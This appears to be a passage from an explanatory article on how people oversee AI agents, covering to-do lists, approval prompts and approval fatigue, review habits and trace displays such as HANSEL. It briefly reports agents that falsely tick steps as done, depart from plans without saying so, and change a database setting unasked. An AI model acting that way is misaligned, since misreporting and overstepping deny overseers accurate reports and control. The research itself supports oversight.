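He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. By this measure, every group averaged 50% or 51%. Someone who trusted all six of the agent's original plans without reading them would have scored 50%. Control over the execution didn't make people's trust in the result better calibrated either. When plans that participants had made worse were excluded, trust in the result was calibrated between 64% and 66% of the time in all four groups.

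A plan can look complete and still fail, as in the currency task, where the agent put both exchanges into one step. It could take only one action per step, so it made one exchange and left out the other. A tick beside that step would have hidden the missing exchange. Participants who could edit plans had a button for splitting a step, and a tutorial had explained the required format, but only 10% to 13% of them got a correct result.

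Editing also made good plans worse. He and colleagues scored plans from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7 when participants could edit them. The alarm plan dropped from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. The true drop may have been slightly larger, because the analysis left out four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

Watching the agent work helped participants most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could correct its actions still got the right result only 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% or 6% for the others.

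Across all groups, the agent took 77% of the required actions, but only 52% of tasks ended correctly. A single missing action could spoil the result. A run could also succeed without matching the reference sequence. When participants controlled only the execution of the repair booking, 12% of runs matched the sequence exactly, but 42% had the right outcome. Some differences were harmless extra steps, so an automatic alert for every difference would produce many false alarms.

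People who helped with planning had more control, but they also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Those who had used automated assistants more tended to trust the agent more, and their trust in its results matched whether the results were correct slightly less well.

Newer models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, and participants had little at stake beyond a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. They also judged plans and results, not items ticked off a to-do list. But the finding about trust may well apply to current agents, because a better model can also write a more convincing flawed plan.

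### What a list is still good for

The main argument for to-do lists is that they help the agent. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* that Codex's plan gives the model a short record of its progress after compaction has removed older parts of the conversation. Without a record like this, an agent may repeat steps it has already finished.

This benefit depends on the ticks being right. If an agent falsely ticks the browser check, then after compaction it sees a finished item and has little reason to return to it, so the false tick misleads the agent as well as the user.

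The benefit also seems to be shrinking, at least for Claude. Anthropic advises developers to turn the tools back on for newer models only if their software uses the calls to log activity or display progress, so on those models the list is mainly for people to look at.

OpenAI's change is weaker evidence that agents no longer need to-do lists. Vaughan attributes it largely to conflicts with the outside tools teams use to track work, such as Linear and Jira. The model sometimes updated its own plan, sometimes the team's board and sometimes both, so the two could show different progress. In unattended runs, nobody was reading the plan. Vaughan still recommends using the model's own plan for long interactive sessions without an outside planner.

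Lists also let users redirect an agent early, which is a stronger argument for them. A step that hasn't started shows what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they asked for. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends asking for a plan before the agent starts coding if a task is complex or hard to describe. In the date-filter run, a user who saw "Change a database setting" on the list could have refused it in advance.

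Results from He and colleagues suggest that this works only when users can recognise what is wrong. Specific details such as dates should make errors easier to recognise, as with reasoning summaries.

For finished steps, users need other evidence. The manual advises them to tell Codex what must be true before a task counts as complete, such as a bug no longer appearing, to have it run the relevant checks, and to review the diff. Products could show the matching command and its result beside each tick. Codex already records both. In the date-filter run, a tick for the full test suite would then appear next to a command that tested one file. Software could also withhold the tick until the right command had succeeded, but only for steps that a command can check.

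## Whether users watch during the run or review afterwards

A user can stop an unwanted database change or a booking for the wrong nights only if they see it before it goes through. Interviews and usage data suggest that few people follow the activity trace while an agent works. Most judge the result afterwards, and many let the agent act without asking them first.

### What people do while the agent works

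In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of them worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. The few who opened the action log skimmed it.

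Users described doing much more work before and after the run than during it. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions and agreed on a plan with the agent. They also split large jobs into small tasks, which the agent finished so quickly that users could just wait for the result. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

The developers discussed post-hoc verification, or checking an agent's work after the run has ended, more than any other form of oversight. How thoroughly they checked depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line of code for a shared system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Many took shortcuts, such as reading the plan instead of the code or treating passing tests as proof that the code was right. Reading only the plan is risky because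 an agent can depart from it without reporting the change, as happened in the date-filter run.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) heard similar accounts from 12 regular AI users, including students. One scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Another checked the agent's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. People who tried the coding interface in *From Watching to Steering* didn't follow the whole trace either, and mostly opened it to answer a specific question. A few inspected it often because this made them feel more in control.

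These groups are small and made up mostly of programmers. People who use an agent to book travel may watch more closely because their own money is at stake, or less closely because they aren't used to reading logs.

### Approval and interruption rates

Larger samples show the same pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work on one message. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of turns, based on a language model's classification of their messages.

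The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so many of these users were reviewing the work every minute or so, often enough to redirect a session without watching each step.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%.

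Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption rate doesn't measure how much people watch. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. The 17% would include a user who came back from lunch to find the agent stuck. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

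Users who stop watching can't count on the agent to ask for their attention. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### What live watching can prevent and what it costs

Users who watch an agent book a hotel can stop it before it pays for the wrong nights, but if they only read the trace afterwards, all they can do is ask for a refund. Watching also lets them redirect a research agent after its first few searches, before it writes ten pages on the wrong question.

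Few agent actions are irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and Claude labeled 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are easier to undo, so the share may be higher for agents that shop or send messages. Even so, a pause before each irreversible action would protect the user and take much less of their attention than watching everything.

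Watching a run takes attention, and people delegate so they can use their attention elsewhere. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed eight people using three agents, including Manus and ChatGPT agent. Six said that being able to take control still left them unsure when to look. One said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Long runs make the problem worse, and between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

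Users can also miss errors while watching. In one of Zhou and colleagues' sessions, the agent's activity list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A user following the text would have missed the error. Users who do spot a mistake may still be unable to get the run back on track. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting the agent didn't work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

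### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts are meant to let users stop watching until a decision is needed. But prompts can appear so often that people approve them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan gives users more to disagree with and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes.

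An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly also get through more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them.

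The wording of prompts adds to the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in shipped products show a command on a single line. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and linked 105 of them to problems with user review. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. Some users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

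By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Two months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The mode's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor has a similar mode and says it interrupts users in only about 7% of chats.

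Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that the automatic check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, but that doesn't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%. Fewer prompts also give users fewer occasions to look at the trace during a run, so the review afterwards matters more.

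### Whether later review stays careful

Review after the run can become a habit too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

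Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were probably looking less closely, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers could reasonably have approved more of it and commented less. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because pull requests waited longer in the queue rather than because reviewers spent longer reading them.

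Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counted 230 merged pull requests from agents in May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The person who started the agent may have read the code before merging it, but GitHub wouldn't show this.

### Where to place confirmation points

An agent can also pause at chosen points for the user to confirm its work so far, a middle option between watching the whole run and checking only at the end. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, while 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

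Zhou and colleagues modelled when an agent should pause for the user to check its work. They had noticed that users who found a bad result looked through the steps from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. An extra pause takes time, but it shortens the search and the rework.

In one of their simulations, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing a step takes 10 seconds. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 12-step task. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo ten steps, which takes 100 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only two steps, which takes 20 seconds. The extra check takes 10 seconds and saves 80 seconds of rework. If the mistake comes at step 11, the extra check saves no rework, but the user doesn't have to inspect the first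 four steps later. That saves 12 seconds, 2 more than the check took. If the agent makes no mistake, the extra check wastes 10 seconds.

Nobody knows in advance where a mistake will occur, so the model weighs each possibility by its probability. If every step has a 91% chance of being right, all 12 are right only 0.91¹² = 32% of the time. For each possible next pause, the model adds up:

- the time to check the work at that point;
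- the chance that everything is right so far × the time needed to finish from there;
- for each step where the first mistake could be, the chance of a mistake there × the time to find it, redo the affected steps and finish the task.

The calculation works backwards from the last step to find the set of pauses with the lowest expected total. It assumes that each step is clearly right or wrong and that an uncorrected mistake spoils every later step.

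Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. A task took 229 seconds on average with pauses where the model placed them, compared with 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The pauses saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the pauses.

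These savings probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. Every pair of runs compared contained a mistake, but in a run without one, extra pauses only add time. Participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked, which made up 78% of the measured time. For someone writing a report in the meantime, waiting wastes less time and each interruption is more disruptive. The model accounts for this by spacing the pauses further apart when checking takes longer.

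More accurate agents need fewer pauses. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a pause at nearly every step when the agent got steps right 70% of the time or less, but only a final check when it got them right 99% of the time. Because the model accounts only for time, Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should require a pause before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

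### An illustrative break-even rule

Delegation saves time only if the user's time spent instructing, checking and repairing comes to less than the time needed to do the task:

instructing + supervising the run + final check + (chance of repair × repair time) < doing the task oneself

The table applies this rule to two invented tasks, with all figures in minutes of the user's time. The chance of needing a repair is 20% for the five-minute task and 30% for the two-hour task. The agent takes 3 minutes on the first and 40 minutes on the second.

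| Task and supervision | Instructing | Supervising the run | Final check | Expected repair | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, final check only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% × 4 = 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Five minutes, watched throughout | 1 | 3 | 1 | 20% × 1 = 0.2 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| Two hours, final check only | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30% × 60 = 18 | 48 | 72 |
| Two hours, two check-ins | 10 | 6 | 20 | 30% × 25 = 7.5 | 43.5 | 76.5 |
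| Two hours, watched throughout | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30% × 15 = 4.5 | 74.5 | 45.5 |

Delegating the five-minute task saves no time if the user watches the whole run. Even a user who checked only at the end would have been quicker doing the task themselves if they then spent three minutes reading the trace. On the two-hour task, the final check could take up to 92 minutes before delegation stopped saving time, which leaves plenty of time for a careful review. The two check-ins help slightly, but only if each takes the user less than about five minutes, including the time to get back to other work.

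The rule leaves out the cost of mistakes that the user never catches. If an agent booking a non-refundable €288 room gets the nights wrong once in fifty runs, those mistakes cost the user an average of €5.76 per run, so it is well worth spending ten seconds checking the dates before paying.

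## Whether step-by-step traces help users find errors

Most people judge an agent's work after the run, so they depend on the activity trace to find mistakes they didn't see happen. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well this works in three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research interface. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of one large technology firm with some experience of agents. Participants missed many errors with every display. The display that seemed to speed up checking also seemed to make people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

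### Wrong results with the ordinary trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as a busy user might. The agent had to add a pizza to an online cart, list a recipe website's tuna appetisers in a file, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of paying for four visits. Participants could intervene or try again.

Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipes and 10 of 12 at the aquarium passes. The scoring was generous, because the agent's default choices counted as correct unless the participant had asked for something else.

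In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items when the cart held two. Nobody could have found that error by reading the log more carefully, because the log was wrong.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Three participants spotted that the aquarium charged different prices on different days, but one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third only weekend prices. Two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

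These figures describe what the person and the agent achieved together, so they combine errors people missed with errors they noticed but couldn't fix or chose to ignore. One participant noticed that the list had only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was good enough. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. This saves time, but users can miss errors that produce believable answers, such as a saving calculated from an estimated ticket price. Participants also described the text, plans and screenshots as repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a run after missing the moment something happened.

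Traces with more technical detail can mislead people. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), one person mistook the text description of a web page's structure for the agent's reasoning and then misdescribed what the agent had done.

### Three ways to shorten the trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of a finished run:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
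- A citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots.
- A requirements-and-assumptions display listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, then the choices the agent had made that could change it.

A requirement is something the user could write down before the run. If the task is to find a train fare for a Friday, one requirement is that the search covers only Fridays. An assumption is harder to foresee. For example, the agent might price a museum membership that doesn't include guests.

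Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back to find it finished, then judged whether its answer was correct. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. The researchers made the summaries by hand, and the full trace was always available alongside the summaries.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
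| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6 min 31 s |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8 min 45 s |

The ranking is weak evidence because each display came with its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The errors in the requirements-and-assumptions tasks may have been easier to find. Scoring also differed when participants replied that they had insufficient information. This counted as recognising the error for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. The gap between the best and worst displays is only six judgements.

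On average, people liked the full Magentic-UI trace least, but the eight who were asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first. Several found it hard to connect the display of requirements and assumptions to what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with that display, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

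The checklist of requirements was based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met was still ticked. A real product would probably have the same weakness. In the Lisbon example, the item "Dates are 14 to 17 May" could be ticked even if the dates were wrong, and the user would find the mistake only by opening the screenshot.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

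The most prominent reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that visiting a website and then its directory of people "seems logical". This is overreliance, but it comes from a sensible way of checking. Another participant described comparing the agent's path with the one they would have taken, and looking more closely where the two differed.

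That method works when the agent leaves out a step. One task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that several people with children had recommended. A participant correctly rejected the answer after noticing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

Checking the order of the steps fails when the agent takes the right step but gets a detail wrong, as in the Lisbon example. A flowchart of that run would have a box for setting the dates but might not show the dates themselves. The user would see that the steps were in the right order and could easily take this as evidence that the price was right. This would explain why the flowchart did worst on wrong answers, though the difference in tasks might too.

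Seeing evidence reassured people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the information they would have used to decide. Others skipped some screenshots, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

A trace, like a research agent's source list, leaves out whatever the agent never looked at. Participants wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One ranked the requirements-and-assumptions display first because it showed this, while the other two summaries made the result seem more certain than it was.

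### What the detection rates mean over 100 runs

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 20 wrong, and its users check every answer as accurately and quickly as the participants in the second study. The table rounds the results to whole tasks.

| Display | Wrong results caught | Wrong results that survive | Right results rejected | Hours spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 8 | 12 | 7 | 9.5 |
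| Citations | 10 | 10 | 13 | 14.4 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 13 | 7 | 0 | 13.9 |

With the flowchart, users detect 39% of errors, so 20 × 0.61 = 12.2 wrong results get through. With the requirements and assumptions, they detect 65%, so 20 × 0.35 = 7 get through. About 14% of the results that users accept would still be wrong with the flowchart and about 8% with the requirements and assumptions, compared with 20% if nobody checked. Checking with the requirements and assumptions takes about four and a half hours longer, but users catch five more errors and avoid wrongly rejecting seven good results. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. It might be for hotel bookings but almost certainly isn't for restaurant suggestions.

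Real users would probably catch fewer errors than the participants did. Two-thirds of the answers in the study were wrong, and participants knew their job was to judge them. Someone whose agent is usually right has less reason to be suspicious. Participants also probably took longer to check answers than ordinary users would, because they were thinking aloud.

### A combined interface against the plain trace

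The third study was a more controlled comparison with 12 new participants. Each person judged four answers using the plain Magentic-UI trace and four using a new interface that added requirements, assumptions and highlighted evidence. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found enough information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot.

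Half the answers were wrong in each condition. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues balanced the order of the tasks and interfaces across participants. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

| Measure | Plain trace | Combined interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
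| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the user caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when the user missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g measures the size of a difference between two averages. Researchers calculate it by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, and then shrinking the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

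In the last row of the table, the averages differ by 4.82 − 3.64 = 1.18 points. The standard deviations, 0.98 and 1.63, combine to about 1.34, and 1.18 ÷ 1.34 = 0.88. With 11 missed errors in each condition, the small-sample correction is 1 − 3 ÷ (4 × 20 − 1), or about 0.96, which reduces g to 0.85.

The 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study can't establish whether the new interface helps. The interval for overall time is wider. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, by just 0.01, and it was one of several comparisons, any of which might have produced such a result by chance.

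Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Their accuracy was four percentage points higher with the new interface because they rejected no correct answers with it, whereas they rejected two with the plain trace.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught a wrong answer. With the new interface, their confidence averaged 4.8 when they accepted a wrong answer and 4.2 when they caught one. With the plain trace, the averages were almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.5. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem completely certain. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere.

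Participants could use a browser freely, which makes the results harder to interpret. Many did the task themselves instead of relying on the trace, which may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so the 13 errors participants caught with each interface may overstate how many people would catch with the trace alone.

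The last two studies used only factual questions, such as which mutual fund had grown least. Their results may not apply to a long code change, or to a booking that the user can look up directly. A company would also have to generate the requirements and highlights automatically, and the model doing so could make mistakes that the researchers' handmade versions avoided.

### Larger tests with and without the reasoning

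None of the three studies included people who saw only the answer, so they can't show whether a trace is better than none. Experiments with reasoning text make that comparison. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) recruited 570 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analysed results from 559. Each person used an AI chat to solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI answered only five correctly, so anyone who copied every answer would score 5.

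| What the group saw | Average score out of 10 | Participants' own estimate | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Reasoning summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning, with the answer behind a button | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The summary made people trust the AI more without helping them solve more problems. This is a fair comparison because both groups used GPT-5. The low score for full reasoning is harder to interpret because GPT-5 doesn't show its full reasoning, so that group had to use a smaller model. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the explanations could still have differed in quality, and the extra button may have changed how people worked.

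People in all three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems. They were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, whatever the AI showed them.

In Palod and colleagues' smaller experiment, people who saw the full reasoning accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw none. But the reasoning may have helped with problems that participants said they couldn't solve themselves. On those, 59% of their judgements were right with the full reasoning, 57% with a summary and 47% with the answer alone, though these subsets are small.

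Neither experiment used an agent's trace, which also contains tool calls and screenshots. These can provide evidence of what happened, so a trace could in principle help more than reasoning text. Live supervision of agents has produced mixed results, though. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people oversaw agents on live websites in four ways. The method more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they could correct one they saw. Intervening also depended on people recognising that a risky moment called for their judgement.

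Even programmers, who can inspect the code itself, miss errors and remain confident. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent wrote code with a hidden fault that still passed the checks provided. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

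Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that difference is presumably time spent on the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

Seeing a task fail its checks made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after a failed one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that the effect wears off quickly.

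### What earlier research on explanations found

Long before agents, researchers tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations did better when the person was more skilled at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was more skilled. Many users delegate work that the agent does better or faster than they could, so they may be poorly placed to improve its results.

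A person and an AI working together can do worse than the better of the two alone but still do better than the person alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people and AI systems of similar ability did better together than either did alone on every task. But explanations gave no apparent benefit over showing how confident the AI was.

Newer experiments found similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of a set of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. With an explanation, accuracy was almost the same, at 48.8%, although people's confidence rose during the experiment. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. People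 who saw only the AI's prediction were already fairly good at telling when to rely on it.

Making users more suspicious isn't enough either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in an AI's answer about research papers with its evidence. People trusted the AI less when they used the display, but they relied on its text about as much. They may not have had time to act on their doubts, because their time was limited and they had to learn an unfamiliar interface.

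Watching an agent can still help people avoid some kinds of error. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied website designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

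The effort of checking may explain part of this mixed record. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people will use an explanation to check an answer if doing so is easy enough. Checking most traces takes a lot of effort. Even with links and highlighted evidence, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study spent nearly four minutes on each answer.

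## Displays that select the evidence a user needs

Checking an agent's work takes less effort if the user doesn't have to search the whole trace for the usually few relevant parts. To develop *HANSEL*, a tool for checking web agents' answers, two researchers went through 96 recorded runs and marked the evidence steps, the ones a person would need to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. On average, a run had 12.26 steps, of which 3.09 were evidence steps, and covered 5.18 pages, of which 2.20 contained evidence. Most of the rest was scrolling, loading home pages, abandoned searches and failed attempts.

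An evidence step can be a search query, a filter, a sort order or a fact on a page. In the Lisbon example, the steps that set the dates, filtered for free cancellation and sorted by price would all count. A user who saw only these steps would have a good chance of noticing that the dates were wrong.

Marking the steps took about 20 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per run, which is longer than most people would spend checking an answer. A practical tool therefore needs software to select the steps. All 96 tasks had a single, checkable answer. The share of useful steps may be higher for tasks without one, such as recommending a restaurant, where the user might want to see every option the agent rejected.

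### Rebuilding the pages behind an answer

HANSEL works on finished runs. One of its examples is a request for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, for which the agent mistakenly searched in Highland Park, a different city. HANSEL processes a run in four stages:

1. It converts the log into a standard list of steps, because different agents' logs have different formats. Each step contains what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the page's address.
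2. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the request, the answer and the steps. It selects the pages and passages that led to the answer. Its instructions tell it to leave out abandoned plans and pages that blocked the agent.
3. A built-in browser opens each selected page and repeats the agent's actions there, so that the filters, search terms and scroll position match what the agent had.
4. HANSEL highlights the selected passages in red on the page.

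The user can see the wrong city in the search box and change it to Detroit on the same page, where the student filter and sorting by price are still in place.

However, HANSEL rebuilds the page on the live website, so unlike a screenshot, it may show different prices from those the agent saw. Repeating the agent's clicks could also place an order twice, so this method suits searches better than purchases.

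The model selected 227 pages, and about 182 of them were among the 211 that the researchers had marked as evidence. Its precision (the share of selected pages that were evidence) was therefore 80%, and its recall (the share of evidence pages that it selected) was 86%. An unnecessary page wastes a few seconds of the user's time. The 29 missed pages, about three for every ten runs, are a bigger problem because the user has no sign that anything is missing. If the missing page is the one where the agent set the wrong dates, the other pages may still seem to fully support the answer. The recall figure doesn't show whether the model was more likely to miss pages that contained errors.

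In a test of HANSEL, fourteen people at a university each checked eight of an agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They submitted what they believed was the correct answer, so they had to fix errors as well as spot them. They used HANSEL for half the tasks and had links to the pages the agent had visited for the other half. The full step-by-step trace was available for every task.

| Measure | Links and full trace | HANSEL and full trace |
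|---|---|---|
| Time, when the submitted answer was correct | 168 s | 130 s |
| Effort, from 1 to 7, when the submitted answer was correct | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Correct submissions, all tasks | 75.0% (42 of 56) | 82.1% (46 of 56) |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 60.7% (17 of 28) | 67.9% (19 of 28) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

HANSEL clearly saved time and effort. People using the links often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser, whereas half of the correct HANSEL submissions came from people who never left the tool. The difference in accuracy was four answers out of 56 and may be due to chance.

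With HANSEL, users' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy, as it did with some of the displays that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Some users checked that the agent had taken the expected actions without looking closely at whether it had taken them correctly. In the 46 trials with correct submissions, only two people opened the full trace first.

### Redrawing the run as a graph

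*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, which keeps more of the finished run but reorganises it as a graph, with a box for each operation and lines showing how data passed between them. Users can open a box to see its inputs, settings and outputs, or run that step again.

A language model writes the graph from the user's prompt and the log. Software then checks that every step the graph refers to exists and that each output fits the next input. These checks would catch a broken graph but might miss one that misrepresents the run.

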